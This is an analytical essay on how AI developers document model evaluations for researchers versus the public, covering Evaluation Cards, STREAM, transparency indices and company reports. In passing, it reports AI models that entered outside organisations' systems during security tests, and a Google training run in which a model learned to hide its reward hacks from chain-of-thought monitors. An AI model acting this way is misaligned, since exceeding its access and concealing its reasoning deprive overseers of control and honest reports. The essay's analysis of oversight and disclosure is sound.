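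AI does badly on several of these tests. Different testers get very different scores for the same model, so a star rating for safety would suggest a precision that does not exist. The action cycle also works best when the customer bears the risk. A diner can use a hygiene grade to avoid food poisoning, but choosing the safer of two AI models does little to protect a programmer from a stranger who uses the other one for a cyberattack. Customers have little reason to act on information about risks of that kind, so the pressure has to come from governments or organised groups. Weil and colleagues caution that these groups may have their own aims.

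The third premise therefore needs a condition. Public documentation serves accountability if a specific body can use it to question the developer and impose consequences for a bad answer, and it serves risk management if somebody then acts differently. Without such a body, a document may still inform people, but the developer decides whether to listen to them.

### A late model card and an incident report

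A recent dispute shows how much accountability depends on the forum, the body a developer answers to. In 2025 Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the results of its safety tests. Google was clearly responsible for the release, and it could be judged against a promise that it and other companies had made to President Biden's White House to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". But the promise was voluntary, the administration that had received it was out of office, and nobody had clearly taken over enforcing it.

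For those weeks, as Transformer pointed out, outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model for dangerous abilities. British legislators also protested. The critics could judge Google's conduct, but they and its defenders could not agree on the standard, because the promise contained no deadline and a late report arguably did not break it. Neither Transformer nor the legislators could fine Google or make it withdraw the model. The only likely harm to Google was to its reputation, and it is hard to tell whether that made it publish the report any sooner.

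The delay would have mattered much less to a researcher, who could check the tests as easily in May as in March. For the public, it meant people were using the model before anyone outside the developer could learn its risks. A commitment to the public therefore needs a deadline, even though a deadline adds almost nothing to a report's scientific value.

The second dispute began with Anthropic's disclosures, between 30 July and 9 September 2026, of four incidents in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems during security tests. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real, but it found no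 attempt at concealment.

This is closer to accountability than a model card is, because it explains conduct after the event and admits fault. A model card accompanies a release, so it can cover only what the developer knew and decided by then. But Anthropic chose the scope of the assessment, which left out a separate incident that British government testers had reported, and it made the first judgement itself. That judgement was mainly about the models. A forum would also want to know who set up the tests, who was supposed to check the connection, and why nobody stopped the models sooner.

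The European Commission, which has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, acted as the forum. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026) said that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations, possibly within the month. The companies may face no penalty, since some lawyers argue that a research exemption means the law does not cover such tests.

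Even so, Anthropic faced questions from a body that could punish it, a power Google's critics in 2025 lacked. But the Commission's interest followed the companies' own disclosures. Where reporting is voluntary, a developer that kept quiet about a similar incident may conclude that it made the right choice.

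## One evaluation result written for two kinds of reader

The fourth premise of the argument for two purposes was that researchers and the public need different content. The Evaluation Cards project offers a way to test this premise because it stores each evaluation result once and displays it in two modes. Research mode is for people who run or study evaluations, and summary mode, the default, is for regulators, policy staff and other readers without technical training. If both groups can get what they need from the same record, the premise is wrong or at least too strong.

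### What the two groups asked for

Reuel and colleagues first gathered 748 sources that might contain recommendations on how to run and report evaluations, and kept 52 papers. Two reviewers independently sorted the 730 recommendations in those papers, and the team arranged the results in five stages, from the design of a test to its publication.

Many recommendations have no field in the cards. The project fills in its records from published sources, so the team left out decisions that seldom appear there, such as commitments made before a test, pilot runs and fixes made partway through. Using published sources saves developers from filling in another form and lets the project cover thousands of models. It also means that readers can learn little from either display about why a developer made its choices.

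The team then interviewed 12 people who use evaluation results, from nine organisations in three regions, between February and April 2026. The abstract and two appendices give the number as ten, but the body of the paper says 12 and the list of participants has 12 entries, so "ten" is probably left over from an earlier draft. Seven of the 12 had technical jobs, such as testing models at a start-up. Five worked on policy, but three of these also ran or led evaluations at government agencies. Only two, a political assistant in the European Union and the head of policy at a non-profit, had purely policy roles. The team found everyone through its own contacts, and the list includes no judges or journalists.

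Nearly all the technical interviewees asked whether others could re-run a test, and several wanted more detail on how testers had scored the answers. The policy interviewees all wanted to know who had reported a score. They also asked for clear conclusions, because policy staff have little time to piece together technical details. They were the main group to ask whether a score came with enough documentation to interpret it. Most policy interviewees also cared about reproducibility, and people in both groups found it hard to compare scores from different setups.

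This overlap counts against the fourth premise, although some of it may come from the three interviewees who did both kinds of work. Reuel and colleagues call the interviews preliminary and expect that more interviews could reveal other types of reader. The project's help page, the EvalEval Coalition's *How to use Evaluation Cards*, already links to separate guides for researchers, policymakers, developers, journalists and the general public.

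### Four signals from one record

The designers turned the interviewees' concerns into four signals, which their software calculates automatically.

Reproducibility is about whether the record contains the settings needed to re-run the test. Completeness is the share of 28 documentation fields filled in for a benchmark, such as its goal, scoring rule and known limitations. Provenance covers who reported the score (the developer, an outside party or both together), whether anyone else has reported it, and which kinds of risk the benchmark relates to. Comparability is a warning that appears when scores for the same model, benchmark and metric differ by more than 5% of the scale, either between one tester's setups or between testers. The warning doesn't account for chance, so on a small test chance alone can trigger it.

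Somebody has to decide what each signal measures, even though the project does not turn the signals into grades or pass marks. In June 2026 the reproducibility check for most tests required only the temperature and the output limit. The current definition, in EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed*, has eight items, including the testing software and its version, the set of questions and, for agents, the number of attempts. Each item counts only for the tests to which it applies.

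The site's front page, EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, now reports that 78% of results lack at least one item, down from 96.5% in June. The collection has grown a great deal, and the new check is more lenient in one respect, because it accepts certain other settings in place of the temperature. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that developers have become more open.

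### Tracing a score of 0.994

Reuel and colleagues use the claim "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to show how much a single score can hide. MATH is the name of a family of tests, and their records trace the claim through five levels:

MATH family → Artificial Analysis → MATH-500 → advanced math → accuracy

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes a collection of results that includes MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems. The score covers the part of the benchmark called "Advanced math", and accuracy is the share of correct answers. If the score covers all 500 problems, GPT-5 solved 497 of them.

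Even the full path leaves some doubt about the number. The three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 disagreed, and the highest, from Artificial Analysis, was 98.9%, not 99.4%. This may be because 98.9% is an average, since the project compares organisations by averaging the scores each one got with different setups. The name "GPT-5" is also ambiguous, because OpenAI uses it for a group of models that includes gpt-5-main, gpt-5-thinking and several smaller versions. Testers can remove some of this ambiguity by publishing their settings. For example, *GPT 5*, a results page from another evaluator, Vals AI, lists a high reasoning effort and an output limit of 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

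The table shows roughly what each mode would display for this score, based on the paper's sample wording and the layout of the current site. It assumes that the temperature and output limit are missing. At least one of them is missing for 95% of GPT-5's results.

| Part of the record | Research mode | Summary mode | Change in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reported it | Artificial Analysis, third party, with the source document | An independent organisation reported this score. | Foregrounded and reworded |
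| What the test is | The benchmark's full documentation | What it measures, its main caveat and its intended users | Compressed |
| Score | Each organisation's score, with the mean, confidence interval and range | The median score, and GPT-5's rank among other models | Compressed |
| Metric | Accuracy from 0 to 1, and details of any model that marked the answers | "Higher scores rank higher." | Compressed |
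| Settings | Missing: temperature, output limit | "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." | Reworded |
| Disagreement | Scores diverge by 0.142 across three organisations, followed by the settings that differ | Organisations have reported different scores, so compare them with care. | Reworded, without figures |

Both columns come from the same record, but they would lead readers to different conclusions. A researcher would see that one organisation reported 84.7%, about 70 problems fewer than 98.9%, and could look for the cause in the settings. A reader of the summary would see only the median, which Reuel and colleagues show there whenever a model has several results. Someone who came to the site to check a headline about 0.994 might not find that number without switching modes.

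The median may also conflict with one of the project's principles. In *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, the EvalEval Coalition promises never to silently merge developers' results with independent ones. Research mode keeps the two apart, but a median of all reported results can combine them.

### When plain wording changes the question

Translating a technical check into ordinary language can also introduce errors into a summary. The sample sentence about settings refers to how testers prompted the model, but the June check behind it covered only the temperature and output limit. If a developer published its full prompt but not the temperature, the summary would still describe the prompting as undocumented. The designers may have meant "prompted" to cover the whole setup, but a policy reader would probably take it to mean the wording of the questions.

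The meaning of completeness changes even more. The software calculates how much of a benchmark's documentation exists. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* uses completeness to mean whether anyone evaluated the relevant risk areas at all. The guide for the general public, also by Reuel and colleagues, similarly uses it to mean whether testers covered safety and fairness. A mathematics benchmark with all 28 fields filled in could therefore score 100% for completeness even if nobody had ever tested the model for safety.

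The guide for researchers, EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Evaluation Researchers*, makes the same switch, so writing for the public isn't the only cause. But the policymakers' version is the question a regulator ought to ask, and the list of tested areas on each model's page helps to answer it, while the completeness score does not. The designers started from a measure of documentation but described a different measure when they explained it to people who have to judge risk.

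Separate explanations also have to be updated when the record changes. The policymakers' guide gives the share of scores with complete setup documentation as about 3%, which fits the June definition, but the front page's figure implies about 22%. A regulator who quoted the guide would understate how much developers and testers disclose, as measured by the project's current standard.

### EvalCards and the right to object

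EvalCards, the framework from Dhar and colleagues, has a similar name but divides the problem differently. The reproducibility part covers what a researcher needs to repeat a test, including the benchmark, metric and prompt behind each score. The accessibility part requires reports to be easy to write, read and find, for instance through a prominent link wherever people download the model. The accountability part covers outside risk assessments, evidence that regulators need and a procedure for challenging the developer's claims. In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, Dhar and colleagues called this third part governance.

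Evaluation Cards does not separate accessibility from accountability. Reuel and colleagues describe summary mode as serving both accountability and plain-language interpretation, and in their profile of a typical policy reader, accountability means knowing who reported a score. For Bovens, accountability means that an actor must explain itself to a forum and may face consequences, so knowing who reported a score identifies at most a party who might be questioned. Dhar and colleagues are right to separate accessibility and accountability, because a report can be clear and still leave readers with nobody to question.

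Dhar and colleagues' sample card for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 contains 13 scores for abilities such as coding and mathematics, but the team could not establish the metric or the prompting method for any of them, which is a problem for researchers. The problem for the public is that Google's announcement mentioned a review by its Responsibility and Safety Committee without giving concrete safety findings, so people cannot judge whether the committee reviewed the model competently. Google's help pages directed users to a developer forum, and the team found no structured procedure for disputing a published result.

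One weakness of the sample cards is that they are so far mostly a document for researchers, because Dhar and colleagues based the preliminary format on the reproducibility part of their framework. The cards include a section for outside risk assessments, but Dhar and colleagues expect developers to provide the procedure for objections separately.

Evaluation Cards lets anyone report an incorrect number and supply a source, and the project keeps a record of its corrections. These reports go to the volunteers who maintain the database. The volunteers can correct a score they copied wrongly, but they are the wrong party for this purpose because they can't make OpenAI explain a score.

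### What neither display contains

Suppose two developers test their models on questions about making biological weapons, and both models score 60%. The first developer had promised not to release any model that scored above 50%, but released this one anyway. The second had set its limit at 70% on the advice of outside experts, and kept to it. If the tests used the same settings, the two results would look the same in summary mode and in research mode. A regulator would want to question the first developer, but couldn't tell from the cards that it had broken its promise.

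To tell the cases apart, the regulator needs to know what threshold each developer applied, what it decided and who can answer for the decision. Reuel and colleagues deliberately do not say whether a score is good enough for safety, the law or a particular use, because the standard varies by country and purpose. The EvalEval Coalition also warns policymakers that the site does not certify models as safe or compliant and does not replace an audit. These limits are sensible for a project that collects other people's results, but they mean that the summary cannot serve as an account of the developer's conduct, however well it is worded.

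Researchers also need more than the record contains. In *ReproEvalCard*, Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) propose a reporting standard solely for reproducibility in systems where a language model is one of several linked steps. They audited 55 papers and found that 75% lacked controls on randomness, such as a fixed starting point for the random choices, and 61% lacked a record of what happened at the intermediate steps. The reproducibility check in Evaluation Cards doesn't require either, and most policy readers would have no use for them.

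The Evaluation Cards record therefore contains mainly what both groups need: the score, its source, the main settings and comparisons with other scores. It largely omits what only one group needs, such as intermediate steps for researchers and release decisions for regulators, which makes the two groups' needs look more alike than they are.

### Whether one record could serve both

An opponent of the fourth premise could answer that the record is only missing some fields. The designers could add the threshold, the decision and a responsible person, to be shown in summary mode, and the intermediate steps, to be shown in research mode. One document with two displays would then serve both purposes.

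This is a good objection. One record could hold everything, and it would have advantages over two separate documents. Researchers and regulators would be discussing the same result, and a reader who distrusted the summary could switch modes to see what it had left out, which would be impossible if the developer published only a summary.

But someone still has to choose what the summary leaves out. In the MATH example, the designers chose to show a median instead of a range and to reduce a 14-point disagreement to a general caution. They also have to decide which caveat about a benchmark is the main one. According to EvalEval Coalition's *What Evaluation Cards is built on*, each family of benchmarks comes with a "Policy Note", a plain-language summary of its documentation. Whoever writes the note has to judge what a policy reader will use it for. These choices matter more when developers summarise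 their own tests, because they have an interest in which results and caveats are left out.

New fields would also stay empty unless developers supplied the content, because the project collects only published information and does not estimate missing values. To fill in the field for its release decision, a developer would have to write down its reasons. It could leave those reasons out of a purely scientific report without making the test harder to repeat.

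The premise therefore holds in a narrower form. Researchers and the public need the same core facts and can get them from one document. Each group also needs some content that the other doesn't, and someone has to write the plain-language version as its own text and check it against the measures it describes.

It is still unclear how well summary mode works for its intended readers. Reuel and colleagues had not run a systematic usability study when they published the paper. Their evidence is comments from interviewees, who were generally positive. One policy interviewee called the time saved "huge", which suggests that having the information in one place helps, but not that readers interpret it correctly. No results from a later study seem to have appeared by early December 2026, and the site is still labelled a beta version.

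Dhar and colleagues have not tested whether their format is useful either, but they propose a suitable experiment. Researchers would give readers a short or a detailed version of a report, then check whether they can find the test conditions, recognise unsupported claims and work out how to challenge them. The same experiment with Evaluation Cards could show whether policy readers notice that a median hides a disagreement and know whom to ask about it.

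## Company model reports: written like research, read as safety statements

Most people who see a developer's test results see them in its model report and never look them up in a database. The company writes the report itself, decides what to include, and addresses it to both researchers and the public.

### From the GPT-4 report to the cards of 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 had one part for scientific transparency and another for public accountability. The main text reads like a research paper. It reports GPT-4's scores on many exams and benchmarks, including a simulated bar exam on which the model scored around the top 10% of candidates. It also explains that OpenAI had predicted some of this performance from smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. But OpenAI withheld the model's architecture, size, training data, hardware and training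 compute, citing competition and safety. Other researchers could buy access to GPT-4 and give it the same exam questions, but they could not find out why it did well or check the prediction by training a similar series of models.

The other part was a system card of about 60 pages on the model's risks, such as false statements, disinformation, cyberattacks and help with weapons. OpenAI had asked more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour. The card shows how an early version of the model and the released version answered the same harmful requests. These examples give readers with no technical training a good idea of what could go wrong, but a few selected answers don't show how often the model gives similar ones.

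OpenAI was therefore fairly open about what its model might do, but not about how it had built it. The leading developers have mostly kept to this pattern as their documents have grown. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. About 12 cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 7 cover cyberattacks and 15 cover the manipulation of people. Another 8 cover safeguards against misuse, and at least 30 cover loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop a model. The section on training takes about a page, and Google placed it under safety measures.

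Google arranged these sections as an argument about risk, which makes the document as much a risk report as a model report. For each kind of misuse, Google starts with the ways somebody could cause harm, then assesses whether the model has reached a "critical capability level", an ability that calls for stronger protection under the company's safety policy. It then describes tests by outsiders and states a conclusion. For chemical and biological weapons, Google also considers whether the model recognised that it was being tested and did badly on purpose. The part on loss of control lists the key assumptions behind the overall assessment.

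OpenAI and Anthropic had moved in the same direction by the end of 2025. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documents for five leading models and found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5 reported the most extensive safety tests. These covered biological risks, cybersecurity, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and several outside organisations had tried to make the model misbehave. Anthropic's document for Claude 4.5 described the whole system in the most detail. It included studies of the model's internal workings, an assessment of the model's welfare, and an investigation of "reward hacking", in which a model exploits a flaw in its scoring instead of doing the task.

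Longer documents still have gaps, but a careful reader can find some of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight companies by an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, notes that Anthropic ran its final safety tests on the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This matters to both kinds of reader because results from an earlier version may not apply to the product. The comparison also notes that the tests covered biological risks but not chemical ones.

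Ordinary model cards have the opposite emphasis. Mamirov and colleagues also examined 100 cards on Hugging Face, where many developers share their models. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, the computing power it needs and the metrics used to test it, while about 65% covered safety tests, often superficially. Most people who download a model want to run it or build on it, so they need the technical details. The leading companies treat many of the same details as trade secrets, and much of the interest in their documents comes from people who worry about the risks.

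Most of these documents have more than one author or intended reader. Mamirov and colleagues point out that engineers concentrate on performance, safety teams on risk and communications teams on public statements, and that the three usually work separately. This may be why a table of benchmark scores and a reassurance about safety can appear on the same page with little connection between them. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, argues that the difficulty lies in connecting the two. A score starts to matter to the public when a company uses it to make a claim about whether the model is dangerous, whether a safeguard works or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Readers can have no way to judge that claim even if they can confirm the score.

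### STREAM's two reasons for better reports

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) proposes a standard for this step from score to claim. After consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, the researchers set out what a model report should disclose about benchmarks for chemical and biological risk. They chose this area because experts agree more about which abilities would be dangerous in it than in most others. The standard covers only what developers report, not how well they ran the test.

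McCaslin and colleagues give two main reasons for the standard, which match the two purposes of documentation. The first is public oversight. Governments and outside experts need evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little, and they need it early enough to prepare defences. This is most urgent when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because the developer usually cannot take them back. The second reason is scientific, since testing for dangerous abilities is a young field and detailed reports would let testers review and learn from each other's methods.

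They also observe that developers present this work as science. OpenAI has said that it treats safety as a science, Anthropic has said much the same, and companies often present their results in the style of scientific preprints (papers posted before peer review). But the reports frequently omit basic facts about method. Many of the tests are private and have little documentation, and some are altered versions of published benchmarks. For example, when OpenAI tested its o3 model, it changed ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory procedures, from multiple choice to open-ended questions to make the benchmark harder and more realistic. This probably made it a better test, but readers need to know about the change because scores on the new version can't be compared with published scores on the old one.

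A paper with such omissions would have trouble in peer review, but a company can publish its report without any review. The scientific style may therefore give a report more credibility with the public than its contents justify. Unlike a specialist, a legislator probably won't notice that the number of questions is missing.

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. The table sorts the criteria by who needs the information. McCaslin and colleagues do not sort them this way, and some placements are debatable.

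| Group | Mainly for researchers | For both | Mainly for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | | The ability and the threat that the test relates to; a sample question and answer | Which results would confirm or rule out a dangerous ability |
| Test construction and scoring | Number and type of questions; origin and quality of the marking rules; who or what marked the answers, how, and how reliably | | |
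| Elicitation (how testers drew out the model's abilities) | Prompting and other techniques | Exact version tested; safeguards active during the test | |
| Model performance | Average or best scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions | | |
| Baseline | How testers recruited the people in the comparison group and got them to do their best | How well those people did, or the reason for not using people and what the developer compared the model with instead | |
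| Interpretation | | What evidence would have changed the conclusion | Overall conclusion; forecasts; time allowed to interpret the results before release; disagreements about them |

By this count, 15 of the criteria mainly serve researchers, 5 mainly serve the public and 8 serve both. The number for researchers is higher partly because six of their criteria are alternatives. Three apply if people marked the answers, and the other three apply if a model did. Almost all the criteria that mainly serve the public are in the last group, which a developer has to complete only once for the whole report.

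Criteria that serve both scientific transparency and public accountability often do so for different reasons. A researcher needs to know which safeguards were active to repeat a test. A regulator needs to know because a model with its safeguards on may refuse dangerous questions that it could answer, so a low score may reflect those refusals and be a poor measure of what an attacker could get from the model.

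STREAM asks companies to report less about their own conduct than a body holding them to account would want. It asks how long a company allowed for interpreting its results and whether anyone disagreed with the interpretation, but not who approved the release or how an outsider can object. STREAM lets a developer withhold a sensitive detail from the public if it gives the detail to an independent body and publishes that body's attestation.

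### How three reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the standard to three reports published between April and June 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Analysts scored the reporting of each test separately. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its version of ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any test, and Google's at most 5 of 19.

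The companies left out different things. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully by at least one. (The comparison elsewhere gives the total as 28, which counts alternative criteria separately.) Google published confidence intervals for a virology test but no scores for human experts, while the other two published the experts' scores but no intervals. Each company could have improved its report by copying the others, and it is harder to argue that publishing a detail would be too costly or dangerous when a competitor has already published it.

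Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests without giving experts' scores, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When the analysts added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. But developers can use expert performance as a threshold for ruling out risk, and these results would have made it difficult for Google to rule out risk that way.

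OpenAI's o3 report used a virology test format that hid the model's improvement over its predecessor, o1. The model had to pick one correct answer from several options, and both o3 and o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which was behind the test, later ran it in a harder form that required picking all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Both models had probably reached the limit of what the easier form could measure. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report, so OpenAI could hardly have warned readers about the difference. Still, anyone who relied on the report would have thought that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

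No report met the remaining seven criteria. None gave a sample question, for instance, or a full account of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities. Anthropic's report included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example, readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan the steps of an attack, which are abilities that differ greatly in how dangerous they are. The comparison suggests that a company could publish one question with the most sensitive words blacked out.

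These scores are the judgement of three people who had helped write STREAM. For most tests, two of them scored the report independently and the group then settled disagreements, but only one made the first assessment of Google's report. They sent their findings to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them. All three reports came out before STREAM did, so the companies were not trying to meet it. The reports were also among the most detailed of their time, and some other companies had released no report for their leading models, so the scores probably make the industry's reporting in 2025 look better than it was.

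The 2025 findings may also be out of date. The analysts had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has headings for several things that STREAM asks for, including threat models, elicitation and outside testing. No one seems to have scored a 2026 report against the standard. The headings alone don't show how well Google's report would score, because most of the failures in 2025 concerned details within sections that already existed.

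### Longer documents and lower scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is broader than STREAM, which covers one kind of test. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point, on topics ranging from training data to protection for whistleblowers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, is the newest edition and was published in December 2025.

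| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Indicators | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Original 100 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Original 100 | Reports that companies submitted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | New set, 9 unchanged | Submitted reports for 7 companies, public documents for 6 |

The 17-point fall in the average after 2024 overstates any increase in companies' secrecy, because the 2025 edition made many points harder to earn. Of its indicators, 55 are new and 36 are altered versions of old ones. A company could once get credit for a vague description of its model's abilities, such as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. To earn a point for a reproducible evaluation, it must publish the code and prompts.

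The index's method also explains much of the rise in 2024. Companies wrote reports for the index that year and disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Only half as many companies submitted reports in 2025. Not submitting a report may explain some of Mistral's 37-point drop, but it does not explain the drops of 29 points for Meta and 14 for OpenAI, which both submitted reports.

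Some of the fall happened because companies disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although it still had one of the highest scores. The ranking also changed. Among the six companies that appeared in every edition, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. Stricter marking alone would lower everyone's score without reversing the order, though a different mix of indicators might reverse it.

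The largest gaps were in training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects of that use. The safety tests that fill the long system cards mostly do not cover these topics. Companies tended to publish tests of abilities and risks, but seldom described the methods in enough detail for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on those questions may score well from memory, so the missing disclosure weakens the scientific value of every benchmark score in the reports.

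Several of the new indicators concern the company rather than the model, including ones on who reviews a model before release, whistleblowers, and the company's promises to governments. The index now covers both purposes, with separate indicators for reproducibility and accountability. But it adds all the points together, so a company could make up for secrecy about its own conduct by publishing its energy use.

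xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, illustrates how much the choice of indicators matters. It scored 14 in the index, tied for last with the image company Midjourney, but about 80% in the scoring by Mamirov and colleagues, among the best of any provider. Their system gives 45% of the marks to safety tests and critical risks, while the index gives 34 of its 100 points to the data, computing power and other resources behind a model. The two projects also assessed different models, and Mamirov and colleagues had three language models vote on whether each topic was covered in detail, which may give too much credit for discussing a subject at length. Even so, a company that publishes a lot about safety but little about how it builds its models will look much more open in their scoring than in the index.

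Wan and colleagues found that five of the largest developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, finished in the middle of the ranking. They suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little to gain from a high one. IBM, which sells mainly to other businesses, scored 95. This suggests that a company can disclose most of this information, although IBM's models are not at the frontier and its secrets may be worth less to competitors.

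### A training problem, published with its numbers

Google's October 2026 disclosures about Gemini 4 Argon included a result useful even to researchers with no interest in the model itself. It concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers read this text, or have another model read it, to catch bad behaviour. If they also penalise the model for what it writes there, it may learn to leave out the incriminating parts and keep misbehaving.

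Google estimated this effect from an existing small training run, not part of any production model, in which training had put direct pressure on the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, picked out the figures from the full report for readers of LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers. During training, features of the model's solutions that suggested reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

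Suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start, and mentioned about 89 of those hacks but did not mention the other 11. If the 26% rise in suspicious features meant 26% more hacks, it would have hacked 126 times at the end, with 80 hacks mentioned and 46 unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would then have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks would have fallen by only about 10%, much less than the 61% fall in words about hacking. The measures must therefore count different things. For example, the model may have gone from discussing a hack at length to mentioning it once. A researcher who wanted to build on the result would need the exact definition of each measure and the number of examples behind it.

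Google also looked at a comparable run after hiding the reasoning, so that training no longer put direct pressure on it. In that run, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes the result much more useful, because it is evidence against the possibility that models just talk less about hacking as training goes on. But Google compared only one pair of runs, and the second may have differed in other ways.

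A developer who monitored the run by searching for suspicious words would have seen a large apparent improvement while the problem was getting worse.

The public would want to know other things, such as whether Google had put the same pressure on models that people use and, if so, who should have prevented it. A mistake at Anthropic shows the difference. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, reports that about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview had exposed the model's reasoning to the training signal, and that this was at least the second such incident at the company. That figure doesn't show how the model's behaviour changed, so it is less useful to science than Google's figures. But it concerns a model that Anthropic gave to outside organisations, and Redwood Research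 could use it to criticise how carefully the company works.

### Marketing or voluntary disclosure

Companies usually publish model reports when they launch a product, and they want customers and governments to trust that product, so there is good reason to suspect that the reports are a form of marketing. McCaslin and colleagues warn that companies in other industries have distorted safety evidence, though they do not accuse AI developers of anything similar. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, tobacco companies paid for favourable research, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

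They do cite milder practices in AI. Companies have tested several variants of a model to find one that suits a particular benchmark, and have compared new models with competitors' outdated scores. Those cases concerned general ability, where a high score helps to sell the product. In safety testing, some developers have reported results only for models with safeguards switched on, which understates how dangerous the models would be if somebody got around the safeguards. Time pressure may do as much harm as dishonesty, since staff often test a model and write up the results under a commercial deadline.

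Some of the material in the reports does not look like marketing. An advertisement would not normally disclose that a model had learned to hide its shortcuts. OpenAI also made ProtocolQA harder and explained the change clearly, when it could have kept the original version. Candour can be good publicity, and a high score on a virology test may impress customers as well as alarm officials, but other researchers can use an honest result whatever the company's motive for publishing it.

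The companies can also reply that no law required them to publish most of this. OpenAI released the GPT-4 system card in March 2023, four months before the first companies made their voluntary safety promises to the White House. Google and others later promised more. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had committed under a G7 code to report its systems' abilities and limits publicly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google also promised to be open about its risk assessments. Competitors that published little or nothing generally faced no penalty, so the companies with detailed reports took on costs and criticism that others avoided.

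This reply is correct, but the law required so little that exceeding it was easy. The companies' own promises are a fairer standard, and Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that these did not always ensure timely publication. The reply also doesn't address the more serious part of the charge, which is about selection. When a company publishes voluntarily, it chooses the tests, the comparisons and the wording of the conclusion, so its report can give too favourable a picture even if every number is accurate.

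One of the STREAM criteria that no report met is that a developer should state what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and whether it decided this before the tests. If a company says that its model is not dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, readers should be able to see which results would have led it to the opposite conclusion. OpenAI has set indicative thresholds for its own use. Anthropic published a threshold for each test in its Claude 4 report, but did not explain how the results would combine into a higher risk rating. Both companies may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, because nobody yet knows how much each test should count. The comparison of the three reports therefore recommends publishing an indicative set of results in advance. This would not bind the developer, which should still revise its interpretation in light of new information. It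 would make the conclusion more scientific, because test results could show it to be wrong, and would give the public a standard for questioning the company.

Another weakness of voluntary disclosure is that companies can stop. AI21 Labs stopped publishing its energy use, and only 7 companies submitted reports to the transparency index in 2025, down from 14 the year before. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models and found uneven progress. It also warned that, under both voluntary commitments and recent laws, organisations increasingly share information privately.

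## How laws divide information among regulators, customers and the public

The law now requires some of this private sharing. Since 2024, the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that make AI developers document their models, and each law determines which readers get which information. The EU's rules are the most detailed, and the European Commission can now enforce them. California's have applied since January 2026, and New York's take effect in January 2027.

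### Three kinds of reader in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Article 53, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires their developers to provide information for three groups. National regulators and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request technical documentation. Customers, meaning companies that want to build on a model, get enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. The public gets a summary of the content used for training.

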